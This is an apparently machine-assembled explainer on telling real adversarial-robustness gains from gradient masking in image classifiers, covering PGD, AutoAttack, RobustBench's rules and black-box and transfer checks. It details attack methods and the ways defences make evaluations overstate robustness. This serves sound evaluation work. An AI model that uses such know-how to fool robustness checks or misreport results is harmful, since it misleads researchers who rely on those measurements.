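# Telling Real Robustness Gains from Gradient Masking When an Image Classifier's Architecture Changes

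## What is gradient masking, and how can a change of architecture cause it?

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one score per class ("cat", "truck" and so on). The class with the highest score is the prediction. An adversarial example is a picture that somebody has deliberately altered to make the prediction wrong, usually by too little for a person to notice. Attacks fool ordinary classifiers quickly. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked a standard ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet photographs. The attack needed three small steps to fool it on the median picture.

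Researchers sometimes try to make a classifier more robust by changing its architecture, meaning the kinds of layers in the network and how they connect. They might replace the activation function (the simple nonlinear function that follows each layer), the stem (the first layers, which turn pixels into features) or the pooling layers (which merge neighbouring features), and then report that accuracy under attack went up. The gain may mean that fewer adversarial examples exist. It may also come from gradient masking, where the adversarial examples are all still there and the new layer has only spoiled the gradients that the test attack follows to reach them.

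### Attacks and adversarial training

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker may make. For images, this is usually an ℓ∞ bound, under which the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x but may not change any pixel value by more than ε. When pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, ε is typically 8/255 for the small CIFAR images and 4/255 for ImageNet. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that this bound does not represent real attackers well. They defend it because it is precise enough to make a claim falsifiable, and because a model that fails under such a narrow threat will almost certainly fail under a realistic one. They also argue that the attacker should know everything about the model, which is called the "white-box" assumption.

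Within the allowed region, attacking is an optimisation problem. The attacker wants the δ that makes the loss L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible, where f is the classifier, y the correct label, and the loss a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one update:

δ⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = P( δ⁽ⁱ⁾ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(x + δ⁽ⁱ⁾), y) ) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. PGD uses only the sign of this rate, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same step size α. The projection P then moves back any value that is now more than ε from the original. The simplest version starts at δ = 0, and others start at a random point in the allowed region. Because PGD ignores the gradient's size, a very small gradient works as well as a large one, provided the computer still calculates the sign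 correctly. A gradient of exactly zero doesn't help the attack, because its sign is also zero and the pixel value doesn't change.

The most effective practical defence uses the same machinery. Adversarial training attacks the model afresh at each training step and trains it on the results. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, credit Madry and colleagues with the formulation that is now standard, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

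min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters and E is the average over training pictures. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the pictures PGD produces.

### An attack can only prove failure

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. There are too many changes to check them all. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 pixel values, and at ε = 8/255 each can take up to 17 whole-number levels, which makes roughly 10 to the power of 3,780 pictures around a single original. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so in practice cleverer methods than enumeration are also infeasible at scale.

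So researchers run an attack and count the pictures that the classifier still gets right. An altered picture that fools the classifier is proof of a failure that anyone can check, but when an attack fails, the picture may be safe or the attack may have been poor. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it means that no attack works, and experiments can only try some attacks. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no allowed change succeeds, but *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the field's public leaderboard, leaves them out because their bounds are often far too low to be informative.

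Write A for measured robust accuracy, R for true robust accuracy, and s for the overestimate, the share of pictures that are breakable but that the attack failed to break. Then

A = R + s, with s never below zero.

Now compare a model containing a new layer with its base model, the same model without the change. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

ΔA = ΔR + Δs.

Experimenters can directly measure only ΔA, the apparent gain in robustness. A claim that the new architecture is more robust is about ΔR, the change in true robustness. In gradient masking, the measured gain comes mainly from Δs, the change in how much the evaluation overestimates robustness. A large overestimate cancels out of the comparison if both models have the same one, but even a small overestimate can account for the whole claimed gain if only the new model has it and the gain is just as small.

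### A rounding layer in one dimension

Consider a minimal example with a single input, x, which starts at 0. The attacker can move x by up to ε = 0.4 in either direction. Let the margin, m(x), be the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The model misclassifies the input when m(x) is negative. The base model has a linear margin, m(x) = 3 − 10x. The modified model adds a rounding layer, which changes the margin to m(x) = 3 − round(10x).

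PGD succeeds easily against the base model. The margin falls steadily as x grows, so the attack moves right. With steps of 0.1, the margin goes from 3 to 2, 1, 0 and finally −1 at x = 0.4. The model misclassifies every point past x = 0.3.

The rounded margin is a step function. It is flat around x = 0, so the gradient and its sign are both zero, and PGD stays at x = 0 no matter how many iterations it runs. It ends with a margin of 3, and the experimenter records the input as robust. But from x = 0.35 onwards, 10x rounds to 4 and the margin is −1. If this input is the whole test set, the base model has A = 0% and R = 0%, while the rounded model has A = 100% and R = 0%. The measured gain of 100 points is therefore entirely Δs.

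Almost any other approach exposes the failure. Trying x = 0.4 directly works, and so does an attack based on BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which runs the real rounding layer forwards but uses the slope of plain 10x to compute gradients. Starting PGD at a random point helps a little. One sixteenth of the allowed interval lies beyond 0.35, so at least one of twenty random starts would land there about 72% of the time. If two inputs both had to land there, the chance per start would drop to 1 in 256, and real pictures have thousands of inputs.

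If ε is 0.33 instead, the linear model still breaks at any point past 0.3, but the rounded model holds at every allowed point because 3.3 rounds to 3 and the margin never goes below zero. Rounding has moved the breaking point from 0.3 to 0.35, so the gain at this ε is all ΔR. PGD started at 0 behaves the same way here as it did at the earlier ε, so neither its output nor the layer's zero gradient can distinguish a real defence from a fake one.

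### How layers hide gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients fail to point towards adversarial examples that exist. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger stress in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) that this can happen by accident. In their case, a training method meant only to protect the privacy of the training data produced, under some settings, models on which PGD stalled after about ten iterations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design, and divides these gradients into shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding.

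Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists two causes, operations without a derivative and numerical instability. Hard thresholds and quantisers (layers that round their inputs to a few allowed levels) are the typical sources. The staircase above is the simplest example, and spiking networks are a full-sized one. Their units replace the usual activation function with a threshold that emits 1 or 0, so the true derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. Researchers can train these networks only by substituting an invented slope, called a surrogate gradient, and an attacker has to substitute one too.

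The choice of surrogate can greatly change the measured accuracy. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, attacked one spiking network with a single gradient step at ε = 8/255, changing only the surrogate. Accuracy without attack was 87.4%. With the surrogate used in training, which they describe as the common choice in earlier work, measured accuracy was 38.79%. When they passed gradients straight through the threshold as if it were not there, it was 85.78%, which would make the network look nearly immune. When they counted a picture as broken if any surrogate in their collection broke it, accuracy fell to 27.8%. Across these measurements s varied by about 58 points, although R did not change.

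The same experiment includes a second network of the same design, but trained by the method the paper proposes. It led the first by 16.0 points under the common surrogate and 13.3 under the full collection. The common surrogate overestimated the robustness of both networks by more than ten points, but most of that error cancelled when one score was subtracted from the other.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time, such as noise inside the network, units that switch off at random, or random resizing of the input image. Each gradient is computed for one random draw and may be misleading for the next. Suppose the useful part of a pixel's gradient is 1 and the noise around it has a standard deviation of 5. A single draw gives the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging a hundred draws raises this to about 98%, which is why attacks on randomised models average over many draws, a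 technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes a randomised classifier, warns that attacks that ignore the randomness overstate robustness, and reports results with EOT.

Vanishing and exploding gradients are too small or too large to use. The 2018 paper associates them with defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in, which amounts to a very deep computation. Saturating activation functions, which flatten out for large inputs, can make gradients vanish even in a shallow network. *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) examines a proposal to protect networks by driving their activations into the flat region. Attacks on these networks had failed because the gradients were numerically too small to use. More than 98% of the gradient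 entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network.

Gradients can also vanish at the end of the network. The gradient with respect to the picture is the sensitivity of the class scores to the pixels multiplied by an error signal, which is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, the error signal is zero and so is the gradient. In a two-class problem with 32-bit arithmetic, a lead of 20 in the raw scores is enough for the probability to round to exactly 1. Dividing both scores by 10 doesn't change the predicted class but lowers its probability to 0.88, so the error signal is no longer zero and the attack has a gradient to follow again.

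Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, traced the apparent robustness of binary networks, whose weights may only be −1 or 1, partly to this effect. On CIFAR-10, PGD with one random start took an ordinary ResNet-18 down to 0.00% accuracy but left its binary-weight counterpart at 26.98%. Twenty random starts lowered that to 17.91%, still an impressive figure for a network with no adversarial training. Then they rescaled the scores before computing gradients, and the attack succeeded on nearly every picture. (Quantising weights, unlike quantising activations, puts no staircase between the picture and the output, so shattered gradients could not have been the explanation for that network.)

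The three classes do not have sharp boundaries. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) replaced only the first layer of a ResNet with a block that solves a differential equation numerically. Without adversarial training, the network kept 62.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031. A comparable ResNet with adversarial training kept 45.24%, and its accuracy on clean images was also about 15 points lower. The design was based on a theorem that the block is stable, meaning that sufficiently small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output. But the theorem guarantees only that some safe radius exists, not that the radius is as large as 0.031 or that the rest of the network keeps the correct label. Huang and colleagues then tested their result further and found that solvers which adapt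 their step size to the input were masking the gradient. An attack with a different loss and another that used no gradients both succeeded. The solver is a repeated computation, which fits the 2018 description of vanishing and exploding gradients, but the adaptive steps caused the masking, not depth as such.

### Why architecture is a special case

A defence added to a finished model, such as a filter that cleans the image first, affects the test but not the model's training. A new layer in an adversarially trained network affects both, because the inner maximisation during training and the attack at test time both use gradients that pass through the layer. If the layer makes those gradients less useful, PGD produces weaker adversarial images during training, which tends to lower R, and a weaker attack at test time, which raises s. These changes have opposite signs in ΔA, so the rise in s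 can hide the fall in R. A layer with better-behaved gradients should have the reverse effects, and the measured gain may then understate the true one.

Training can also create masking that nobody built in. Tramèr and colleagues note that the parameters θ influence both halves of the min-max problem. The training loss falls if the model becomes robust, but it falls equally if the loss surface changes so that the training attack finds only harmless images. They found the second outcome in an ImageNet network adversarially trained against a single-step gradient attack. At test time, the same attack caused 26.6% errors when computed on the network's own gradients, while perturbations computed on a different, undefended network caused 36.3%. This case fits none of the obfuscated kinds. The gradients were not random, and they were larger on average than an ordinary network's (a norm of 0.17 against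 0.10), but they pointed in the wrong direction.

Both routes may be at work in an experiment from *Defensive Quantization* (2019), which re-examines a proposal by Rakin and colleagues. They had reported that networks became much more robust when the activations went through tanh, a saturating S-shaped function, and then a quantiser. *Defensive Quantization* trained three versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training, then attacked each with PGD on its own gradients and with PGD perturbations made on a separately trained network (a transfer attack).

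| Network | No attack | PGD on its own gradients | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision (base model) | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| Tanh, 2-bit activations | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| ReLU6, 2-bit activations | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

The white-box column gives ΔA = 71.03 − 50.51 = 20.52 points, which would be a large gain. But transferred perturbations are also allowed perturbations, so the accuracy in the last column is an upper bound on R too. The tanh network's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 61.57%, and its overestimate is at least 9.46 points. This removes nearly half of the gain, less any small overestimate for the base model. The rest is doubtful too, because the tanh network does 4 points worse than the base model on transferred PGD, even though that attack is weak here and leaves the base model 15 points above its white-box accuracy. In the last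 row, ReLU6, which clips activations to the range from 0 to 6, went through the same 2-bit quantiser and showed no gain and no sign of masking, so most of the masking is due to tanh.

Researchers now routinely check for gradient masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, introduces a new activation module and includes an analysis of obfuscated gradients. Training against multi-step attacks makes it harder for a network to learn masking but does not rule it out. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked pictures. They trained the same network on CIFAR-100 with the same settings and changed only the random seed. From one seed to another,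 accuracy under 10-step PGD rose from 24.41% to 28.72%, while accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard test ensemble of four attacks, fell from 20.27% to 10.42%. By their criterion, seven of ten seeds showed masking at those settings. None did when they doubled the batch size, and all ten did when they cut the weight on the robustness term to a third. A new layer that happened to cause masking during training could therefore appear to improve robustness by about four points under PGD while roughly halving accuracy under AutoAttack.

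## What does AutoAttack test, and where does it fall short?

AutoAttack became the standard test because of cases like those TRADES networks, where it exposed the masking that 10-step PGD had missed. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Anyone who runs PGD has to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a bad choice makes a weak model look strong. AutoAttack removes those choices by running four attacks with the same settings for every model. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

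The public *AutoAttack* code (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists the current set of attacks, which dates from August 2020. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) counts the forward and backward passes each attack uses on an image that survives all of them. A forward pass computes the class scores, and a backward pass computes a gradient.

| Attack | Settings | Forward passes | Backward passes |
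|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | one run of 100 steps | 100 | 100 |
| APGD on targeted DLR | 9 target classes, 100 steps each | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 target classes, 100 steps each | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |

Square Attack, the only one of the four that uses no gradients, takes just over half of the 9,727 passes.

### APGD and its two losses

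APGD, short for Auto-PGD, takes the same signed steps as PGD but adds momentum, so each move carries over part of the previous one. Its main novelty is how it sets the step size. PGD overshoots the best point if its fixed step is large, and may not reach it before the run ends if the step is small. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range, and shortens it as the run goes on. In a 100-step run, it checks progress at shrinking intervals, after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on.

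*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), which reuses the rule, gives it as a formula. At checkpoint wⱼ, APGD halves the step size η if either of these conditions holds:

- N < ρ · (wⱼ − wⱼ₋₁), where N is the number of steps since the last checkpoint that raised the loss, and ρ is 0.75.
- APGD did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since then.

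At step 22, for example, η halves unless at least 17 of the steps so far have raised the loss. If fewer have, the run is probably jumping back and forth across a peak. The condition on the best loss catches runs in which the loss repeatedly rises and then falls back. After each halving, APGD restarts from the best point so far, so a bad stretch wastes some steps but doesn't undo earlier progress.

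AutoAttack runs APGD on two losses. One is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. As the binary networks showed, its gradient vanishes when the model is so confident that this probability rounds to 1. The other loss, the difference of logits ratio or DLR, avoids that problem. Write z for the logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities, and z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ z₍₃₎ for the three highest in descending order. Then

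DLR(x, y) = − ( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

The bracket in the numerator of the DLR loss is the margin, so the loss is negative when the prediction is right and positive when it is wrong. Multiplying every logit by a factor c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c, so the factor cancels. For example, if the logits are 30, 10 and 5 and the first class is correct, the loss is −20/25 = −0.8. Dividing all three logits by 10 gives −2/2.5, which is also −0.8. The loss is the same function of the image at either scale, so its gradient is the same too. The gradient of cross-entropy at 30, 10 and 5 would be too small to guide the attack. DLR doesn't need the kind of rescaling that Gupta and Ajanthan had to choose for their binary networks.

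The denominator uses the third-highest logit because, with the second-highest, the ratio would equal −1 for every correctly classified image and the loss would have zero gradient.

The current version of AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the picture towards one chosen wrong class t:

DLR_t(x, y) = − ( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − ( z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎ )/2 )

Rescaling cancels here in the same way. AutoAttack runs this attack once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but only nine of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet.

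### FAB and Square Attack

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB). Unlike APGD, which searches for the highest loss within a fixed distance ε, FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. AutoAttack then checks whether that change is within ε.

To find it, FAB treats the network as linear around the current picture. If the correct class leads class t by a margin m, and g is the gradient of that margin, the nearest point on the boundary between the two classes lies at an ℓ∞ distance of m / ‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. For the one-dimensional base model from the previous section, with margin 3 − 10x, this gives the exact breaking point, 3/10 = 0.3, in one step. Real decision boundaries bend, so FAB moves slightly past the estimated boundary,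 computes a new estimate there and repeats. At each step it also pulls the point partly back towards the original picture. Whenever it lands in a wrong class, it records the distance and moves part of the way back to look for a closer crossing.

Rescaling the logits multiplies m and g by the same factor, so it doesn't affect FAB either. On the rounded version of the model, however, g is zero, so the formula divides by zero.

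Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, took a different approach and dispensed with gradients. Their attack is a random search:

1. Shift every pixel value by +ε or −ε, in vertical stripes one pixel wide with random signs.
2. Pick a square at a random position. Inside it, reset the shift in each colour channel to +ε or −ε at random.
3. Run the model on the result. Keep the new square if the correct class's margin has shrunk, and otherwise discard it.
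4. Repeat until the prediction is wrong or the queries run out.

The squares start large and shrink on a preset schedule (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, 2022), so the search moves from coarse changes to fine ones. Every step also uses the full ε. On the rounding example at ε = 0.4, each draw is therefore either +0.4, which causes a misclassification, or −0.4. The chance that ten draws in a row are all −0.4 is about 1 in 1,000. PGD with twenty random starts failed on the same example 28% of the time.

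Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that gradient masking does not affect their attack, and report that it sometimes beats gradient-based attacks on standard benchmarks. But without gradients the attack needs many queries, because each query only shows whether changing one square helped, while a single backward pass gives a direction for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image.

### Why the score is the worst case for each picture

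Each of AutoAttack's four attacks gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Counting an image as broken if any of the four breaks it can give a tighter one. For example, if two attacks each break half of the images, their combined robust accuracy is 50% when they break the same half and zero when they break opposite halves, so it can't be worked out from their individual scores.

To save time, AutoAttack runs its attacks in order and tries each one only on the pictures the network still classifies correctly. On one strong adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 93.27% on unaltered pictures, 73.90% after APGD on cross-entropy and 71.08% after targeted APGD. FAB then fooled the network on one more picture out of 10,000, and Square Attack fooled it on none. These two attacks took 19.5 of the run's 23.5 hours.

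This is the usual pattern when adversarial training is the only defence. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a fast form of adversarial training, reports that FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples on its networks that APGD had missed, and describes this as consistent with the absence of gradient masking. That caution is justified, because a masked network would give the same result if Square Attack's random search also failed on it.

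### What AutoAttack found in 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. They measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case according to their results section, or all but two according to their introduction. The drop exceeded 10 points in 13 of 49 cases and 30 points in 8.

The code's documentation includes a later table of CIFAR-10 results under ℓ∞ attack, which Croce and Hein stopped updating in 2021. The largest fall is for a regularisation method by Jin and Rinard, from a reported 71.22% to 1.35% under AutoAttack. The k-WTA activation function, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, fell from 52.4% to 18.50%. For 13 of the 42 models with a reported figure, that figure is within a tenth of a percentage point of AutoAttack's. Most of those 13 come from 2020 papers, where the evaluation presumably already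 used AutoAttack or an attack about as strong.

The middle of the table matters more for claims about architecture. Madry and colleagues' original adversarially trained network, which has no unusual layers, fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and many similar networks lost 2.5 to 5 points. The attack may not explain all of these drops, because some reported figures come from a subset of the test images or from another network trained the same way. Still, 3 points is more than many of the gains researchers claim for a new layer. If they tested the new network with PGD but took the base model's AutoAttack accuracy from a published table, they could find a gain of that size where none exists.

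### RobustBench's rules and warnings

AutoAttack became the standard evaluation on the RobustBench leaderboard in October 2020. The leaderboard's maintainers accept only models that meet three conditions, which, according to *RobustBench*, are meant to keep out defences that make standard attacks fail without improving robustness.

- **The model must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to the picture.** Layers that quantise the input violate this and leave only gradient-free attacks, which are generally weaker. The paper's authors knew of no defence that relied on zero gradients alone and was competitive.
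- **The forward pass must be deterministic.** With random layers, both the gradient and the prediction change from one run to the next.
- **The forward pass must not contain an optimisation loop.** A model that solves a small optimisation problem for each picture is expensive and awkward to differentiate.

The RobustBench maintainers accept that these rules may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred a reliable evaluation to one open to every defence. They plan to relax the rules if reliable standard tests for the excluded models appear. Their documentation also makes an exception in principle for defences with provable guarantees, which may improve robustness even though they break a rule.

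Most new activation functions and pooling layers satisfy all three conditions, but they can still cause masking, because a gradient can be non-zero and misleading. For example, the ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues trained against a single-step attack would have easily met the gradient condition.

The RobustBench leaderboard lists accuracy on unaltered images and two measures of robust accuracy. One is accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other is the best known robust accuracy, meaning the lowest that anyone has obtained with a valid attack. The maintainers invite outside evaluations for the second measure, particularly with adaptive attacks, which they regard as complementary to AutoAttack. The top CIFAR-10 model scores 73.71% on both measures. The next entry, MeanSparse, adds a sparsifying operator to an already trained network. Its accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10%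 under APGD with BPDA, which is its best known robust accuracy.

A further column marks AutoAttack results that may be unreliable. In September 2021, Croce and Hein added automatic checks to the code for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. The software now warns about zero gradients, randomness in the model, and cases where Square Attack breaks pictures that survived the gradient attacks. *RobustBench* applies that last warning when Square Attack reduces robust accuracy by more than 0.2%. A working gradient should normally be more useful than a random search, so a late success by Square Attack suggests that something is wrong with the gradient.

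These warnings are useful when they appear, but their absence is only weak evidence that the evaluation is reliable. The zero-gradient check misses layers that make gradients misleading rather than zero. The Square Attack check works only if a random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed. Users can also overlook a warning. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) call the randomness warning "easy-to-miss" and say that they applied AutoAttack to a randomised defence without realising that AutoAttack could fail.

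### How much AutoAttack misses on ordinary networks

Newer attacks show roughly how much AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of networks with no masking layer. AutoAttack targets the wrong classes with the highest logits, but Melamed and colleagues argue that the top-ranked one need not be the easiest to reach. Suppose that one class trails the correct class by 2 and closes the gap at a rate of 1 per unit of perturbation, while another trails by 5 but closes the gap at a rate of 10. The first needs 2 units and the second only half a unit. Their method, MALT, takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, divides each gap by the size of its gradient, and runs targeted APGD on the nine classes with the smallest results. (FAB uses the same linear estimate, but recomputes it at every step.) For two ImageNet pictures that AutoAttack failed to break, MALT succeeded with target classes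 ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

In tests on nine robust models at the usual values of ε, the MALT attack succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and on a few more.

| Dataset | Models | Further drop in accuracy under MALT | Largest drop in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 0 to 0.07 points | 7 of 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 0.02 to 0.06 points | 3 of 5,000 |

MALT needs about a fifth as many passes as AutoAttack in the worst case. On one model, scoring all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100 left accuracy at 59.84%, so a wider choice of targets did not lower it further. RobustBench now includes one of MALT's CIFAR-100 results, which puts the leading model's best known accuracy at 42.66%, compared with 42.67% under AutoAttack.

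Other attacks depart further from AutoAttack's design. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* lets the perturbation exceed ε during the search, then brings it back within bounds. It reports a higher success rate than AutoAttack across 105 robust models, with much less computation. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built ensembles from a large pool of attacks that, like FAB, search for the smallest successful perturbation. Under ℓ∞ attack, these ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 defences not used to build them. AutoAttack did better on the other three, even though its settings date from 2020.

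Scionis and colleagues also point out that AutoAttack doesn't estimate how far its result is from the worst case. They measure this gap by comparing an ensemble with the best result from their whole pool of attacks on each picture. This is an improvement, but an attack outside the pool could still beat the pool's best result. Their other criticism is that AutoAttack tests only a single value of ε. When they moved ε away from the leaderboard's setting, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ranking under ℓ∞ attack. A new layer that raises true robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 may therefore lower it at another ε, even without gradient masking.

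For ordinary adversarially trained networks, MALT puts the known part of AutoAttack's overestimate at less than a tenth of a point. If the same held for a network with a new layer, a measured gain of one or two points would be almost entirely real, at least for the networks and images tested.

### Why a new layer can be different

A standard adversarially trained network gets its robustness from training and has no special component at test time for an attack to work around, so a general-purpose attack loses little. A new layer may be such a component, but AutoAttack doesn't adapt to it. Its three gradient-based attacks differentiate the network as built, and none substitutes a better-behaved layer in the backward pass, as BPDA does. DLR and FAB are unaffected by the scale of the logits, but neither can correct a gradient that is zero or points the wrong way. If the layer spoils the gradient,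 AutoAttack has to rely on Square Attack, which uses no gradients but is limited to 5,000 queries. MALT's small gains are little evidence about this case, because MALT follows the same gradient.

Square Attack can also fail against randomised models, because it keeps a square if the margin shrinks, and the margin may shrink by luck. Boytsov and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks that had no adversarial training. Square Attack cut the accuracy of a single network to about 1%. When they trained three such networks and picked one at random for each query, accuracy under Square Attack rose to 76%. The networks were no more robust than before, since ordinary PGD still reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 2%.

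AutoAttack's version for randomised models, "rand", runs untargeted APGD on cross-entropy and on DLR, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws. In the earlier example of a gradient entry of 1 with noise of 5, averaging 20 draws gives the right sign about 81% of the time, which is usually enough for an attack that takes 100 steps. But this version leaves out FAB and Square Attack, so it has no gradient-free attack for cases where the gradients are misleading as well as noisy. Adding Square Attack may not help. Boytsov and colleagues built a randomised ensemble of networks with a gradient-masking front end, and it kept 90.8% accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images under the rand attacks followed by Square Attack. Perturbations computed without the front end cut its accuracy to 18.2%.

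## What do black-box, transfer and attack-strength checks reveal?

Researchers rarely know in advance that a new layer masks gradients, so they look for symptoms. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* listed five in 2018, and Carlini and colleagues expanded the list into a long checklist a year later. Most of the checks compare two attacks, one of which should do at least as well as the other. If the weaker attack succeeds more often, the stronger one has missed adversarial examples.

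A failed check therefore proves that the measured accuracy is too high, and the cause is gradient masking unless somebody set up the attack badly. Passing a check is much weaker evidence, because a different attack might still expose a problem. The 2018 paper warns that its list of symptoms may not cover every case. Carlini and colleagues call their own items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect some completely ineffective defences to satisfy all of them.

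### Black-box attacks should not beat gradient attacks

An attacker who knows the whole model can do everything an attacker who sees only its outputs can, and can also use the gradient. Gradient attacks should therefore break more pictures than gradient-free attacks. Carlini and colleagues apply this rule to individual pictures too, and recommend studying any that only a gradient-free attack breaks.

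SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) is a gradient-free attack. It moves every pixel value up or down by the same small distance, first in a random pattern and then in the opposite pattern, and estimates a slope from the difference in the margin. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) tested published defences with a set of attacks that included SPSA. The accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence fell from 75% to below 10%.

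SPSA works against the rounding layer from the first section if h is large enough. With h = 0.1, the margin is 4 at x = −0.1 and 2 at x = 0.1, so the estimated slope is −10, the same as the base model's. With h = 0.01, both margins are 3, so the estimated slope is zero and the attack fails as PGD does.

Huang and colleagues' stabilised neural ODEs fail the black-box check by a wide margin. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. The CW attack uses the raw-score margin instead of cross-entropy.

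| Network | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODE blocks throughout, no adversarial training | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| ODE block in the first layer only, no adversarial training | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| ResNet trained with TRADES | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

This version of SPSA was a weak attack, with 20 iterations of 32 samples each. On the ResNet it was weaker than PGD, as expected, by about 21 points. But on the network with one ODE block, it caused the network to misclassify at least three quarters of the images that had survived 1,000 steps of PGD.

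To confirm that the adaptive solver caused the masking, Huang and colleagues trained networks of the same design with fixed-step solvers. Those networks had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while one with an adaptive solver had 71.20%. An adaptive solver's steps change as the attack alters the image. In one network, the solver's intermediate point moved from 0.262 to 0.244 over 1,000 PGD iterations. Huang and colleagues argue that such changes disturb the gradient enough to mislead PGD.

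Some layers also defeat black-box attacks. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined nine defences that run an optimisation on each test picture. One of them adjusts the picture to raise the classifier's confidence in the class it already predicts. This rarely changes the prediction, so it can't add robustness. But it makes the classifier highly confident almost everywhere, which hampers any attack that relies on the class scores, including Square Attack.

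The defence's designers reported 79.2% accuracy. RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label, reduced this to 66.6%, the same as for the network without the defence. The designers' own label-only attacks left accuracy at 86.0% with or without the defence, against 88.0% on clean pictures. Because those attacks barely harmed the base model, they couldn't show whether the defence helped. AutoAttack has no label-only attack, so researchers have to add one.

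### More steps should help, up to a point

An attack that takes many small steps can correct its direction along the way, so it should beat one that takes a single large step. When the single-step attack is stronger, the longer attack has probably got stuck. In the original evaluation of one of the nine defences, single-step attacks were often stronger than PGD. The defence's designers reported 51.02% accuracy under a transferred single-step attack. Croce and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 3.7% with an attack adapted to the defence.

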